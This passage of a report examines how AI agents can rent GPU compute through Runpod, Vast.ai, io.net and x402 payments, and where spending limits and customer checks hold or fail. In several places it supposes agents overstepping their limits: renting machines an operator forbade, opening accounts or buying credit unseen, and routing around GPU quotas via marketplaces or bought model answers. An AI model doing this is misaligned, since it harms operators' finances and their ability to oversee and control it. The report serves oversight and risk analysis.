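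Runpod therefore ends unfinished work instead of letting a debt grow. This helps an operator whose agent has started a pointless job, but it frustrates one whose agent is nine hours into a ten-hour training run. Runpod can email a warning when the balance falls below a level the customer chooses, but according to an older Runpod guide, these warnings are off by default.

### Ways to add credit

Runpod accepts cryptocurrency as well as cards, which it processes through the payments company Stripe. It takes prepaid cards, which Lambda and DigitalOcean refuse, but recommends depositing at least $100 at a time when using one because Stripe has its own minimums to deter fraud. Businesses paying more than $5,000 can ask the sales team for an invoice and pay it by bank transfer or card.

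Runpod blocks a payment method after the third failed attempt. According to Runpod, the payment processor may also block all payments from the account, usually for about 24 hours, if it detects several failures in a short period. Thieves test stolen cards by trying one after another, and Stripe's software has trouble distinguishing them from legitimate customers who keep retrying. Software often retries after an error, so an agent could get its operator's payments blocked by accident. An operator would do better to have the agent stop and report the first decline.

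Runpod can top up a customer's credit automatically, a feature it calls auto-pay. The customer saves a credit card and sets a balance threshold and a top-up amount. When the balance drops near the threshold, Runpod charges the card for that amount, at most once an hour. An older guide listed a minimum balance of $100 for using auto-pay, but that requirement no longer appears in the billing documentation.

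Auto-pay removes much of the protection of prepayment, because the opening balance no longer limits the loss. The top-up amount still limits how fast money is lost, since an account that adds $25 at a time can charge the card no more than $600 in a day. Runpod recommends auto-pay to avoid interruptions. That makes sense for a company whose website depends on its GPUs, but an operator who leaves an agent unattended may want it to stop when the balance runs out.

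### What $80 per hour rents

The default limit covers everything an account uses, including Pods and Runpod's Serverless service. How many GPUs that allows depends on the price of each:

| GPU | List price per hour | Most that $80 per hour rents |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | $0.27 | 296 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.89 | 89 |
| H100 PCIe | $2.89 | 27 |
| H100 SXM | $4.39 | 18 |
| B200 | $7.99 | 10 |
| B300 | $8.99 | 8 |

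These prices are for Secure Cloud, Runpod's more expensive tier. For Community Cloud, which uses machines from independent hosts, Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA H100 GPUs from $2.89/hr* lists a price of $1.99 an hour, so the $80 hourly limit would cover 40 H100s. The maximums are a little lower if storage counts toward the limit, and Runpod may not have that many GPUs free. Still, a new Runpod account can in principle rent 18 to 40 H100s, while AWS's published defaults don't allow a new account to rent any.

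Hyperscaler quotas are divided more finely. SkyPilot's instructions show that AWS has separate quotas for on-demand and spot requests for P-family machines. Azure counts processor cores, and customers need a support ticket to raise the quota for most of its GPU machines. An account can exhaust one quota while having plenty of room under another. To find the most an agent could cost, an operator has to list the quotas, work out which machines fit under each and look up the prices. At Runpod, that maximum is a single number, which stays the same when Runpod adds a new kind of GPU.

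A cap on the number of GPUs, by contrast, is a poor guide to cost. At Runpod's prices, an account with Parasail's four-GPU limit could spend $1.08 per hour on RTX A5000s or $35.96 on B300s. A dollar limit, however, gives little indication of how much computing power the customer gets.

The number of GPUs that the $80 hourly limit allows also changes with prices. Spheron, a competitor that tracks GPU prices, found Runpod charging $3.99 an hour for an H100 SXM on October 12, 2026, when $80 rented 20 of them. After the price rose to $4.39, it rented 18. The number varies much more over longer periods. When an H100 cost $8 an hour, $80 would have rented 10. At the $1.70 an hour that SemiAnalysis reports for one-year contracts in October 2025, it would have rented 47.

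These swings hardly matter to an insurer estimating a loss, because the $80 limit is set in dollars. A regulator would find it harder to work out how much computing an unfamiliar customer can use, because the same limit allows more computing if GPUs become cheaper or newer ones do more work for the same money.

Some of Runpod's other limits appear to follow from its hourly spend limit. According to Runpod's *3,200 Gbps Infiniband GPU Clusters*, anyone can rent a cluster of up to 16 GPUs in two connected machines, while larger clusters, of up to 64 GPUs, require a higher spend limit. Sixteen H100s in a cluster cost $76.64 per hour, just under the default limit of $80. But sixteen B200s cost $153.44 per hour, so an account with the default limit could not run them, despite the claim that anyone can rent a cluster of that size. Unlike Lambda's clusters, Runpod's have no minimum term.

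Serverless also caps the number of workers, the machines that process a customer's requests, and this cap rises with the account's balance. According to a Runpod help page, customers need at least $100 of credit for up to 10 workers and more than $300 for 30, and they must contact support if they want more than 60. Which cap applies first depends on the GPU. Workers with one H100 cost $5.89 per hour each, so the $80 hourly spend limit allows only 13. Sixty of the cheapest workers cost $34.80 per hour, so the worker cap applies first.

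### The most an account can spend

At $80 per hour, an account can spend $1,920 in a day and $57,600 in 30 days. The agent that ran up $6,531 on AWS in 24 hours would have needed more than three days to spend as much at Runpod.

The 30-day figure is uncertain because the limit can rise within those 30 days. Runpod raises it automatically over time based on the account's history, and customers who need a higher limit sooner can contact support and explain why. The billing documentation doesn't give a timetable or a maximum. The default may also have changed, since a new user in an old post on Answer Overflow, which archives online help discussions, asked how to raise a limit of $30 per hour. It is safer for an operator to check the account's current limit than to assume it is still $80. The documentation explains how to get a higher limit but not how to set a lower one, so an operator who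 considers $80 per hour too much has to rely on the prepaid balance to cap spending.

A fixed balance gives a much firmer answer. Suppose an operator pays in $500 and the limit stays at $80 per hour:

| Auto-pay setting | Most the account can spend in 24 hours | Most it can spend in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Off | $500 | $500 |
| Adds $25 at a time | $1,100 | $18,500 |
| Adds $80 or more at a time | $1,920 | $57,600 |

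With auto-pay off, the hourly limit affects only how soon the money runs out. At $80 per hour, $500 lasts six and a quarter hours. A single H100 SXM would take almost five days to use it up, which gives the operator longer to notice a mistake, but the loss is the same. A large auto-pay amount can also waste money, because if the agent finishes shortly after a $1,000 top-up, most of it is left unspent and Runpod won't refund it.

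The first row holds only if the agent cannot add credit. Turning off auto-pay stops automatic charges, but an agent that can use the billing page and a saved card could still buy credit. The operator has to keep the agent away from both for the $500 to be a real ceiling. A prepaid card can be a backstop, because the agent cannot spend more than the operator has loaded onto it.

### What each company knows about the customer

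Customers sign up on Runpod's website and can then start renting, subject to the credit rules. Runpod's sign-up instructions don't mention an identity document. By default, Runpod logs customers in with a code sent by email.

Runpod's terms require customers to declare that they are not on US sanctions lists or located in embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, according to *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance* on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service. ConductAtlas' *Ban on Re-Registration After Termination* describes a rule against opening a new account after Runpod has closed or suspended the old one, and counts similar rules at 270 of the 343 platforms compared. These promises give Runpod grounds to close an account, but they don't establish that the customer's statements are true.

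The companies that handle a payment usually know more about the payer than Runpod does. A card's issuing bank knows who holds the card and why it refused a payment. Payment processors don't pass on the specific reason, which Runpod attributes to privacy rules, so it refers customers to their bank. The bank has no reason to receive Runpod's records of which machines the account rented and for how long.

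For cryptocurrency payments, the payment processor may run a full know-your-customer (KYC) check. Runpod tells customers to complete any required KYC verification before their first cryptocurrency payment. Its older guide names Crypto.com and recommends opening an account there and completing its checks in advance, as a backup in case a card fails. Crypto.com would then know who the customer is and that they paid Runpod, but it would not learn from the payment whether they rented one small GPU or eighteen H100s.

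Runpod doesn't make clear whether every cryptocurrency customer goes through this check. In *What Are On-chain Payments?*, an older help page, Crypto.com said US merchants could not yet accept payments from other companies' wallets. If that restriction still applies to Runpod, which is based in San Francisco, customers paying through Crypto.com need a Crypto.com account. But Runpod now refers to "processors" without naming them, and each may have its own rules.

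Runpod also does not say whether a processor gives it the customer's verified name, so "KYC required" on a payment page does not prove to a regulator that the GPU cloud knows its customers. An investigator looking into a suspicious job would probably have to start with Runpod's record of the account and payment, then ask the processor or bank who paid. An investigator starting from a known person would have to get that person's payment records from the processor or bank, then ask Runpod which account the payments funded.

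That trail leads to whoever opened the payment account. If an agent pays from its operator's verified account, the check still identifies the person answerable for the agent, but it can't show whether that person approved the purchase or knew about it.

### Why Runpod keeps sign-up fast

In Stripe's account of its work for Runpod, Greg Wester, a product manager at Runpod, says that "every point of friction in the payment flow is a growth bottleneck." Wester says users start GPU jobs in under a minute and the checkout has to keep up. Runpod's annual recurring revenue has passed $120 million since it began using Stripe in 2022. Link, a digital wallet that stores a customer's payment details, accounts for 26 percent of transactions.

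Stripe published this to sell its own products, and it doesn't show how much of the growth came from a quick checkout. The commercial reasoning is still plausible. CoreWeave's older manual review could take three business days, which is a small delay for a customer about to sign a five-year contract. Someone who wants to spend $10 this afternoon probably wouldn't wait that long, and the review might cost more than Runpod would earn from the sale.

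Runpod screens payments with Stripe's Radar software to detect fraud and reduce chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a payment after the cardholder disputes it. Chargebacks are a risk even with prepaid credit, because someone with a stolen card can use the GPUs before the card's owner notices. The hourly limit may also help by restricting how much a new account can use in that time. But fraud software looks for payments that are likely to be fraudulent or disputed, so it isn't designed to catch an agent using a company card with its operator's approval.

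Runpod says the limit protects customers from unexpected charges caused by "misconfigured workloads or runaway processes". An agent that accidentally launches far too many machines fits that description, and a limit of $80 per hour usefully restricts its spending. Runpod doesn't present the limit as a safeguard against an agent acquiring computers that its operator has forbidden. Such an agent could run eight H100s for weeks without reaching the limit, and its successful payments might also count as the good account history that earns a higher limit.

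## Vast.ai: a marketplace of independently owned machines

Vast.ai runs a marketplace for GPUs that other people own. Its hosts range from individuals with one gaming PC to large data centers. An agent that wants eight H100s has to open an account and pay in advance, as at Runpod, but it then has to find a host offering eight H100s.

### How a rental works

A host installs Vast.ai's software on a machine and lists it, choosing the price, the date the listing ends and the smallest number of GPUs a customer can rent. Several customers can share an eight-GPU machine, each with their own GPUs. The listing also shows the machine's location, a performance benchmark and a reliability score. Customers search the listings and pick one, either themselves or through a program.

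Each rental creates a contract between the renter and the host that fixes the price and end date, so a host who raises the price can charge only new customers the higher rate. The renter usually gets a container, an isolated software environment on the host's machine. Vast.ai deducts the charges from the renter's balance and pays the host.

A renter who pays the fixed on-demand price can keep the machine until the contract ends. Renters can also bid for cheaper, interruptible machines, but Vast.ai pauses their work if someone else bids more.

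### What Vast.ai checks about renters and hosts

A renter creates an account, verifies an email address and buys at least $5 of credit. According to Vast.ai's billing documentation, renters can pay by card through Stripe, or in cryptocurrency through BitPay or Crypto.com. The documented steps don't include an identity document or a company check, though a payment processor may carry out its own checks, as some do for Runpod's customers. The cheapest GPUs on Vast.ai cost about $0.07 an hour, so $5 would rent one for almost three days, excluding charges for storage and data transfer.

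Vast.ai may know little about the renter. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) says it may collect a customer's name, address and telephone number. Customers can decline to provide these, but they may then be unable to use some features. Invoices identify customers only by email address unless they add other details.

Vast.ai requires new hosts to verify their identity and accept a hosting agreement, according to *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. Its guide for hosts describes the agreement but not the identity check, so a renter who relies on that check should ask Vast.ai about it.

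Vast.ai also labels some machines "verified". According to *Understanding Verification*, software assigns this label based on a machine's uptime, hardware, speed and popularity with renters. The label indicates that a machine works well but gives no information about its owner.

Vast.ai applies its strictest checks to data centers. To earn the data center label, a host must be a registered business, and its owner must provide government-issued identification. The host also needs a security certificate for the building, such as ISO 27001, and a contract or invoice connecting the business to that building. According to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, Vast.ai also records who owns the business and where its money comes from.

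Vast.ai could therefore have a passport on file for the owner of a data center but only an email address and a payment record for the customer using it. This makes commercial sense because the host checks reassure customers about where their data goes. But a regulator who sees "identity verification" on Vast.ai's website should find out whether it applies to hosts or renters.

### The balance as a quota

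Vast.ai's billing documentation doesn't mention a default cap on the number of machines an account can rent or on its hourly spending. The company may have one that it describes elsewhere or doesn't publish, so an insurer should ask. Vast.ai limits how often programs can send it requests, but that only slows an agent that is renting too many machines. Customers of its serverless service can set a maximum number of machines for each application.

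If an account has no other cap, its prepaid balance limits the total cost but, unlike a quota, not the number of GPUs running at once. At September's market price, $500 buys about 152 hours on one H100. An agent could use eight H100s for 19 hours or, if hosts had that many free, 152 of them for one hour. Runpod's default hourly limit would prevent such a burst.

The operator loses $500 either way, but the balance does little to limit how much an agent can do before anyone notices.

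When the balance reaches zero, Vast.ai stops the account's machines and schedules their data for deletion, allowing more time for customers with a history of higher spending. Vast.ai continues to charge for storage in the meantime, and it periodically bills any saved credit card for the amount owed. A customer with a saved card can therefore spend more than the prepaid amount, even if they never turned on automatic top-ups. The extra cost should be small, since the stopped machines no longer have GPUs attached, but it continues until someone deletes them.

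Vast.ai's automatic top-ups, called autobilling, work like Runpod's auto-pay but weaken the spending ceiling much more. Runpod charges the card at most once an hour, while Vast.ai's billing documentation lists no maximum frequency or total, so the card's limit may be the only firm limit on spending.

Vast.ai recommends an email alert for when the balance falls to about 75 percent of the autobilling threshold. If the threshold is $100 and the card works, Vast.ai should top up the balance at $100, before it falls to $75 and triggers the alert. The alert therefore helps detect failed payments, but it might not warn an operator whose agent is spending too much as long as payments succeed. Alerts from the card's issuer would be more useful for catching overspending.

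Autobilling works only with credit cards, so an account funded with cryptocurrency and with no saved card has a firmer spending limit. Vast.ai still advises cryptocurrency customers to save a card as a backup to protect their data from deletion. That is sensible for a business that can't risk losing its work, but an operator who wants a hard limit would do better to leave the card off and keep copies of anything important elsewhere.

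Some customers with older accounts may have even less protection. According to a January 2025 version of the billing documentation, they could ask for a "debit mode" that kept machines running after the balance fell below zero. The current version no longer mentions this mode, but an operator with an old account should check whether it is still on.

Customers can also transfer credit to another user, and Vast.ai cannot reverse the transfer. An agent with full access to the account might therefore send the operator's money to the wrong person. *Vast.ai Documentation* describes API keys with specified permissions, so an operator can give an agent a key for managing machines and leave billing to a person.

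### Who can stop a rental

Four parties can end an agent's work on Vast.ai, and each knows something different about it:

| Party | What it knows | How it can end the work |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent's instructions and, with access to the account, its charges | Stops or deletes the machines |
| Vast.ai | The email address, payments and all rentals on the account | Stops the machines when credit runs out, and enforces its terms |
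| Host | What happens on its own hardware | Can switch the machine off, though this would break the contract |
| Payment processor | Who paid and how much | Refuses further payments, so the balance runs out |

Only Vast.ai and someone with access to an account can see all of that account's rentals. If an agent rented 50 machines from 30 hosts, each host would know only about the rentals of its own machines. Hosts are also unlikely to find heavy use suspicious, because Vast.ai tells them to expect customers to run GPUs close to full capacity. A host who did notice something odd would have to contact Vast.ai, because there is no established way for hosts to message renters there.

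Vast.ai's terms of service include its acceptable use policies and billing terms, according to *Vast.ai GPU Cloud Computing Resources (2025)*. The *Privacy Policy* describes some of the ways Vast.ai enforces them. The company uses customers' personal information to detect fraud and may look for people with several accounts. It may also give the information to law enforcement in response to a subpoena or a request for cooperation. These measures could help an investigator after an incident, but an agent paying with its operator's card for an ordinary job would give Vast.ai little reason to investigate.

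Vast.ai expects customers to automate their rentals and provides an API and a command-line tool for doing so. *vastai*, a set of instructions for AI agents that lists Vast.ai as its author, starts with a key from an existing account. Before giving an agent the key, an operator should check the terms on automated accounts and suspension, since losing the account mid-job could mean losing the work.

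### What the operator gives up

An agent that moves a job to Vast.ai also moves the job's data, possibly to a computer in a stranger's home. Containers separate renters from one another, but the host still controls the machine. Vast.ai acknowledges in its *Security FAQ* that hosts' security "varies significantly" and that individuals may take fewer precautions than data centers. It advises customers with sensitive data to encrypt it and to use only certified data centers, which they can select with the Secure Cloud filter. Encryption protects stored files, but a job normally has to decrypt them to use them.

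Vast.ai argues that hosts have little incentive to snoop because they would risk a reputation that took time to build, and finding anything valuable in customers' files would take effort. This is fairly convincing for a long-established host and a folder of unlabeled images, but less so for a new host with no reputation to lose, or for passwords and API keys, which are easy to recognize and quick to use. Vast.ai tells customers not to store credentials on rented machines, but an agent may need some to download its data or save its results, and a careless agent could expose the operator's other accounts.

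Personal data raises a legal problem too. Vast.ai's *Data Processing Agreement*, which covers data protected by European law, requires a written contract with any subprocessor, a third party that Vast.ai appoints to process a customer's personal data. Data center hosts sign a separate data agreement with Vast.ai. An operator should ask whether an individual host also counts as a subprocessor before an agent sends personal data, such as medical records, to that host's machine.

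When an agent moves to Vast.ai, the operator also loses the controls it set up at the hyperscaler, which may include rules about which data its programs can read and logs of what they did. Vast.ai itemizes charges for GPUs, storage and data transfer, so an operator with access to the account can see that a machine ran for six hours, but would need other records to find out what it did. If the agent opened the account without telling anyone, the operator might first learn of it from a card payment.

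Reliability also varies. *Vast.ai*, a review of the marketplace by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, describes its reliability and performance as unpredictable. Their first test machine, in Czechia, worked, but they judged the platform best suited to individual developers and hobbyists. Renters can reduce the risk by choosing verified machines, for which Vast.ai typically favors uptime of at least 99.99 percent, or less than an hour of downtime a year. An agent that picks the cheapest listing may get a less reliable machine. It may not save money either, because the hourly rate excludes data transfer, which hosts price themselves.

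Some of these problems also limit the agent, though the lack of company logs doesn't. The agent has to save its progress often, in case a host's machine fails or another renter outbids it, and move to a new machine when a contract ends. Sending a large dataset to each new machine takes time and costs money.

### Whether marketplaces make quotas pointless

Vast.ai has more than 10,000 listings, but its scattered machines cannot replace a large cluster for training a large model. Renting them therefore does not get around a hyperscaler's GPU limit for that purpose. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters, sending the updates from one step took about 0.35 seconds in a Lambda cluster. It would take almost 19 minutes over a good home connection of one gigabit per second. Sending the updates for 1,000 steps would take 13 days, and the renter would pay for the data transfer.

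Vast.ai offers clusters, but when Nanos and colleagues reviewed it, customers had to request them, and the reviewers had not been able to try one. Its containers also ruled out the standard tools for coordinating work across many machines. An agent that needs hundreds of closely connected GPUs will therefore probably need a person's approval, whether from a hyperscaler, CoreWeave or Lambda.

The reply fails when a job fits on one machine. Vast.ai publishes a guide to fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, a model of the same size, on two RTX 4090 gaming GPUs. The method, QLoRA, compresses the model to about half a byte per parameter, or 35 gigabytes, and trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The compressed model fits in the two GPUs' combined 48 gigabytes of memory. An agent whose hyperscaler quota is zero could do this work on a single rented machine.

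It also fails for large jobs that an agent can divide into independent parts, like the million documents in the earlier example. If one machine goes down, the agent can give that machine's share to another. Running many copies of a finished model works the same way, provided each copy fits on one machine. For these jobs, the number of GPUs an agent can use depends mainly on its account balance and on what hosts have available.

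## x402 and io.net: compute sold directly to agents

Runpod and Vast.ai take cryptocurrency only from customers who already have an account. x402, a protocol for paying for individual web requests, lets sellers take payment without requiring an account. The buyer's software pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. Several companies now use x402 to sell computing to AI agents, including the GPU marketplace io.net. It advertises machines that agents can rent without human help, although someone still has to open an account first.

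### How an x402 payment works

Web servers answer each request with a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402 means "Payment Required", but hardly any website used it for decades. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, built x402 around this code. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues announced in *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* that Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare would create a foundation to promote it.

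According to Cloudflare's *x402*, a purchase has five steps:

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a model's answer to a question.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the stablecoin it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet, software that holds a secret key, signs a payment. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It can do this itself or use a company called a facilitator.
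5. The server provides the service and confirms the payment.

The simplest version has a fixed price. In another, the agent authorizes a maximum and the seller charges for what the agent used, which suits a model's answer because its length isn't known in advance.

### What a wallet tells the seller

An account lets a seller recognize a returning customer and collect what the customer owes, and a wallet can do both. The seller sees the same address each time, a valid signature shows that whoever controls the wallet's key authorized the payment, and the customer pays before receiving the service. Browser Use, which runs web browsers for AI agents, automatically creates an account the first time a wallet pays and uses the wallet as the customer's identity from then on, according to its *Browser Agents Can Now Pay With Crypto*.

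A signature doesn't show who controls the key, or whether a person or an agent decided to pay. It also doesn't show how many customers a seller has, because one operator can run many paying agents, as Value the Markets' *AgentKit Unveils New Toolkit for AI Verification in Online Transactions* points out.

Some facilitators check payments for the seller. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes screening payments against US sanctions lists and for signs of high-risk transactions. Coinbase does this before the payment settles, so if a payment fails, the buyer isn't charged and the seller doesn't have to provide the service. A payment that passes is one where Coinbase has not linked the address to a sanctioned party or a known risk. The seller still doesn't learn the buyer's name, and the check doesn't cover what the buyer will do with a rented machine. Sellers can also use another facilitator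 or none, so a regulator cannot assume that every x402 payment has been screened this way.

If someone bought the stablecoins with a card, the bank that issued the card knows more about the buyer, but the wallet itself may require little information. According to Coinbase's *FAQ*, users log in to its wallet for agents with an email address and a one-time code.

### What io.net lets an agent do

io.net launched its service for agents in March 2026, at first calling it Agent Compute. According to the company's press release, in The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), agents can rent GPUs, run jobs and release the machines without human intervention. The chief executive, Gaurav Sharma, argued that agents' dependence on people for infrastructure would otherwise become a bottleneck. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* went further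 and claimed that an agent could rent GPUs without a KYC form or a login.

io.net's own instructions contradict that claim. According to *Agent Cloud*, the agent needs an API key from the customer's io.net dashboard. Customers open an account with a Google, Apple or GitHub login or a code sent by email, according to io.net's *Start using IO Cloud*. These logins reveal little about the customer, but someone still has to create the account and give the agent its key.

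With the key, the agent can search for hardware, estimate the price, start containers or virtual machines and shut them down. For more specialized clusters, customers email the sales team.

io.net charges prepaid credit, which customers can buy by card, in the stablecoin USDC or in io.net's own coin. If the agent requests a machine that costs more than the balance, io.net returns an x402 bill for the difference. The agent pays it in USDC and tries again. It can also top up in advance, with between $1 and $10,000 in one payment. At the H100 prices in io.net's *GPU cloud for AI agents*, $2.10 to $3.50 an hour, $10,000 would rent eight for 15 to 25 days.

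Under io.net's current instructions, the agent should ask the account's owner before topping up or sending a payment. An earlier version didn't mention approval. io.net doesn't describe a technical check that would block unapproved payments, so an operator who wants to make approval compulsory should enforce it in the wallet.

The press release promised spending limits and resource caps, but the instructions for agents don't explain how to set them or give a default for the whole account. According to the instructions, io.net estimates how long the credit will last, warns the agent when less than 24 hours remain, and ends the rental when the credit runs out.

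Hyperbolic, another GPU marketplace, made similar promises in 2025. An agent could send payment, but the process still started with a customer's account. *Pay for GPUs and AI Inference Models with Crypto* announced that agents could pay in three stablecoins and "operate without human intervention". It also predicted that within ten years AI systems would produce more than all of humanity. To pay, the customer logged in to a dashboard, opened the billing page, connected a wallet and transferred stablecoins, which Hyperbolic converted into credit.

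### Answers, tasks and machines

Much of what companies sell to agents through x402 is a single result, such as an answer from a language model, an article or a search of a financial database. Browser Use sells tasks, such as opening a website and reporting its headline. In each case the seller chooses and runs the software, and can refuse a request.

An agent that rents a whole machine can run any program that fits on it, and the seller sees much less of what it is doing. A few companies rent machines this way. AgentMetal rents ordinary Linux servers to agents that pay from a wallet, but some later actions, such as rebooting or deleting a server, require an account key that customers get through an emailed code. x402layer's *x402 Singularity Compute* describes GPU machines from Vultr and DigitalOcean that customers pay for in stablecoins. Because x402layer is a reseller, the cloud provider's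 account checks and limits presumably apply to x402layer, and an investigator who started with Vultr might have to ask x402layer who had rented the machine.

Hyperscalers themselves use x402 mostly for small purchases. In May 2026, the Solana Foundation (2026), which supports the Solana blockchain, launched Pay.sh with Google Cloud. It lets an agent with a funded wallet buy services without a Google account, such as answers from Google's Gemini models or database queries in BigQuery. Pay.sh applies its own rate limits and quotas, but the announcement includes no figures. The announcement also lists Cloud Run, which runs customers' own programs, without details of what an agent can do there.

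AWS previewed a payment service for agents the same week (Christopher, *The Week Solana Brought Google to x402*, 2026) and made it generally available on August 18 (AWS, *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). The service lets buyers' agents pay other companies. It connects to a directory of more than 10,000 services, many of which charge less than a dollar (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*). AWS's customers use the service for paywalled articles, model answers, financial research and hotel bookings.

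Neither hyperscaler has announced GPU rentals for agents that have only a wallet, so the ordinary quotas still apply to its GPU machines. But in the earlier example of classifying a million documents, an agent could buy a million model answers instead of renting machines. At a tenth of a cent each, the answers would cost $1,000, and none would count against the GPU quota on the operator's cloud account.

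### How much agents actually buy

Coinbase's facilitator has processed more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million, an average of about 28 cents each. That is enough to rent one H100 for about five minutes at September's market price. Some of these payments may have been for GPU rentals, but most were probably for much smaller purchases.

Estimates of genuine trade are lower still. Reynolds (2026) reported in March that x402 handled only about $28,000 a day, much of it from tests and transactions meant to inflate the numbers. CoreWeave's daily revenue is around 1,400 times that. Even if all the x402 money had been spent on GPUs, it would have rented about 356 H100s around the clock at September's price.

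Other estimates are hard to reconcile. Vaughn, in *Half of x402’s Transaction Volume Is Artificial*, puts total volume at $24 million over 30 days, or $800,000 a day. Removing half would leave $400,000, yet Vaughn also puts real volume near $28,000, which makes sense only if most of the remaining half isn't commerce either. Two very different figures come from the data company Artemis. Four Pillars, citing Artemis early in 2026, said the artificial share had fallen from around 90 percent to the 20s. Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* cites Artemis as finding that more than 95 percent of activity wasn't exchange between buyers and sellers. The first figure covers manipulation, while the second also includes messages and tests not intended as sales.

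None of these figures separates computing from other purchases, or agents from ordinary software. They may also miss some rentals, since io.net accepts plain USDC transfers as payment for its x402 bills. BlockEden.xyz puts io.net's rentals in early 2026 at more than $20 million, but that figure includes human customers, and Agent Cloud didn't open until late March. The companies have shown that an agent can pay for computing, but they haven't published how many agents rent GPUs or how many do so without a person choosing the provider.

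### Where the limit moves

When an agent buys from a seller that sets no quota, the operator has to limit the money instead. Wallets and cards offer several ways to do this:

| Limit | What it caps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet balance | The total loss, until someone adds money | How fast the agent spends it |
| Cap per payment | The size of one purchase | The number of purchases |
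| Session budget | Spending in one session | The number of sessions |
| Daily cap | Spending in one day | The number of days |
| Approved payees | Which sellers the agent can pay | What it buys from them |
| Card limit | The debt on the card | Spending from other sources |

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* describes a session budget with an expiry time. AWS's software checks each payment against the budget before the wallet signs it, so the limit holds even if the agent misreads a reply as permission to spend or pays twice after an error. But if the operator's software opens a new session for every task, 40 tasks with $50 budgets could cost $2,000. The operator should decide who can open sessions as well as how much can be spent in each one.

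A fixed list of approved payment addresses might block legitimate payments, because io.net tells agents to take the address from each new bill and never reuse an old one. An operator could approve io.net as a service instead. But approving a reseller or gateway approves everything it sells, which may include both single answers and whole machines.

Suppose an operator opens an io.net account, gives an agent the key and puts $50 in its wallet. The agent converts all of it to credit and starts eight H100s at $3.50 each per hour, or $28 an hour in total. Ignoring fees, the money lasts an hour and 47 minutes, and then io.net ends the rental. No quota has applied, but the operator cannot lose more than $50 unless the agent has access to more money.

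The balance also limits how much the agent can lose to a mistake, but a small mistake can use up more than half of it. io.net charges for the first hour at the start and doesn't refund it. If the agent's program crashes after three minutes and the agent shuts the machine down, it has spent $28 and has $22 left. It can't start eight H100s again, because io.net would bill it for the missing $6 and its wallet is empty. AgentMetal's default cap of $50 per payment would have made no difference, because the agent never had more than $50.

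If the agent instead has a company card with a $20,000 limit, the balance no longer constrains it much. At September's price, $20,000 rents eight H100s for about 32 days, or 64 for about four days if the seller has that many free. The operator can't count on the card issuer to question a payment, so the remaining limits are the seller's and the card's own.

A daily cap of $200 would help. The agent could keep two H100s running but not three, and it would need 100 days to spend $20,000. Companies already offer virtual cards for agents, including for corporate expenses, according to The Block's *Google Cloud, Solana Foundation roll out new pay-as-you-go system for AI agents*. But some GPU providers, such as DigitalOcean, reject virtual cards.

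The operator could also keep the card and use it to put $50 in the agent's wallet. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* recommends giving an agent permission to spend from a wallet without ever showing it a card number. However, the card statement would show a purchase of stablecoins rather than a GPU rental, so the operator would need the wallet's records to find out where the money went.

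### Small purchases and absent customers

For an honest operator, a wallet can be safer than a separate account with each service. An agent that uses ten paid services might otherwise need ten accounts, each with a key that could be stolen and a bill to check. A thief who takes over a wallet containing $50 can take only that amount, whereas a stolen cloud key may let the thief rent anything the account can. Stablecoins also make very small purchases practical, because the minimum fee on a card payment can exceed the price of a single answer.

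The payment records can be good too. AWS logs each payment its agents make, and every x402 settlement leaves a transaction on a blockchain. According to Coinbase, the buyer and seller can also arrange for the server to sign its offer and a receipt, although Coinbase's software doesn't do this by default. An operator could learn from these records that the agent paid a certain seller $28 at noon, which is more detail than a monthly card statement gives. The records would not show what the agent ran on the machine.

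Critics object that nobody on the buyer's side has agreed to anything except the price. A person who opens an account accepts terms that forbid certain uses, and the seller at least knows where to send a complaint. A seller that deals only with wallets can refuse further payments from an address, but it may have no customer to warn or sue if a rented machine attacks someone else's network. Range's *Agentic payments compliance* adds that sanctions evaders would want fast, automated payments with no pause for review. Range sells compliance tools, so it benefits from this worry, but the payments do lack that pause.

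The objection is weaker for io.net, which requires an account first. Vast.ai may also know little about a renter, but a seller that uses x402 can make a sale without collecting even an email address, and software can complete the whole purchase. Whether the law requires compute sellers to learn more about their customers is a separate question.

### "Know your agent"

Some researchers and companies want sellers to check agents roughly as banks check customers. Under this "know your agent" proposal, an agent would carry proof of who it acts for. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which has taken on a draft standard called KYA-OS, poses three questions: which agent is this, who sent it, and did that person authorize what it is trying to do?

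In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) argues that a person or institution that delegates to a software agent remains the legal principal, however independently the agent acts. The task is therefore to limit what the agent may do on the principal's behalf and to keep evidence that it stayed within those limits, which Gong calls "bounded autonomy".

An agent renting GPUs might present a digital certificate stating that it works for a particular company and may spend up to $500 on computing this week. The seller would check the certificate before accepting payment. If the agent then asked for 64 H100s, the seller could refuse or call the company. This would help most when an agent is disobeying a responsible operator, because the operator would want to know and could cut off the agent's funds.

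A certificate's reliability depends on how well someone has checked that the company exists and authorized the agent, and sellers have to agree on whose checks to trust. Some schemes establish less. The AgentKit tools that Value the Markets describes can show that a unique human is behind an agent while protecting that person's privacy. That could support a limit of one account per person, but it wouldn't identify anyone an injured party could sue.

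Naming a responsible company doesn't settle who pays, either. If an agent misuses a rented machine, the operator may blame the model's developer, the wallet provider or a seller whose reply misled the agent. The named company may also have too little money to cover the damage. Gong describes a chain of delegation in which each of these parties can affect whether the agent follows its instructions. A certificate checked by the seller at the start of a rental can't establish what happens later.

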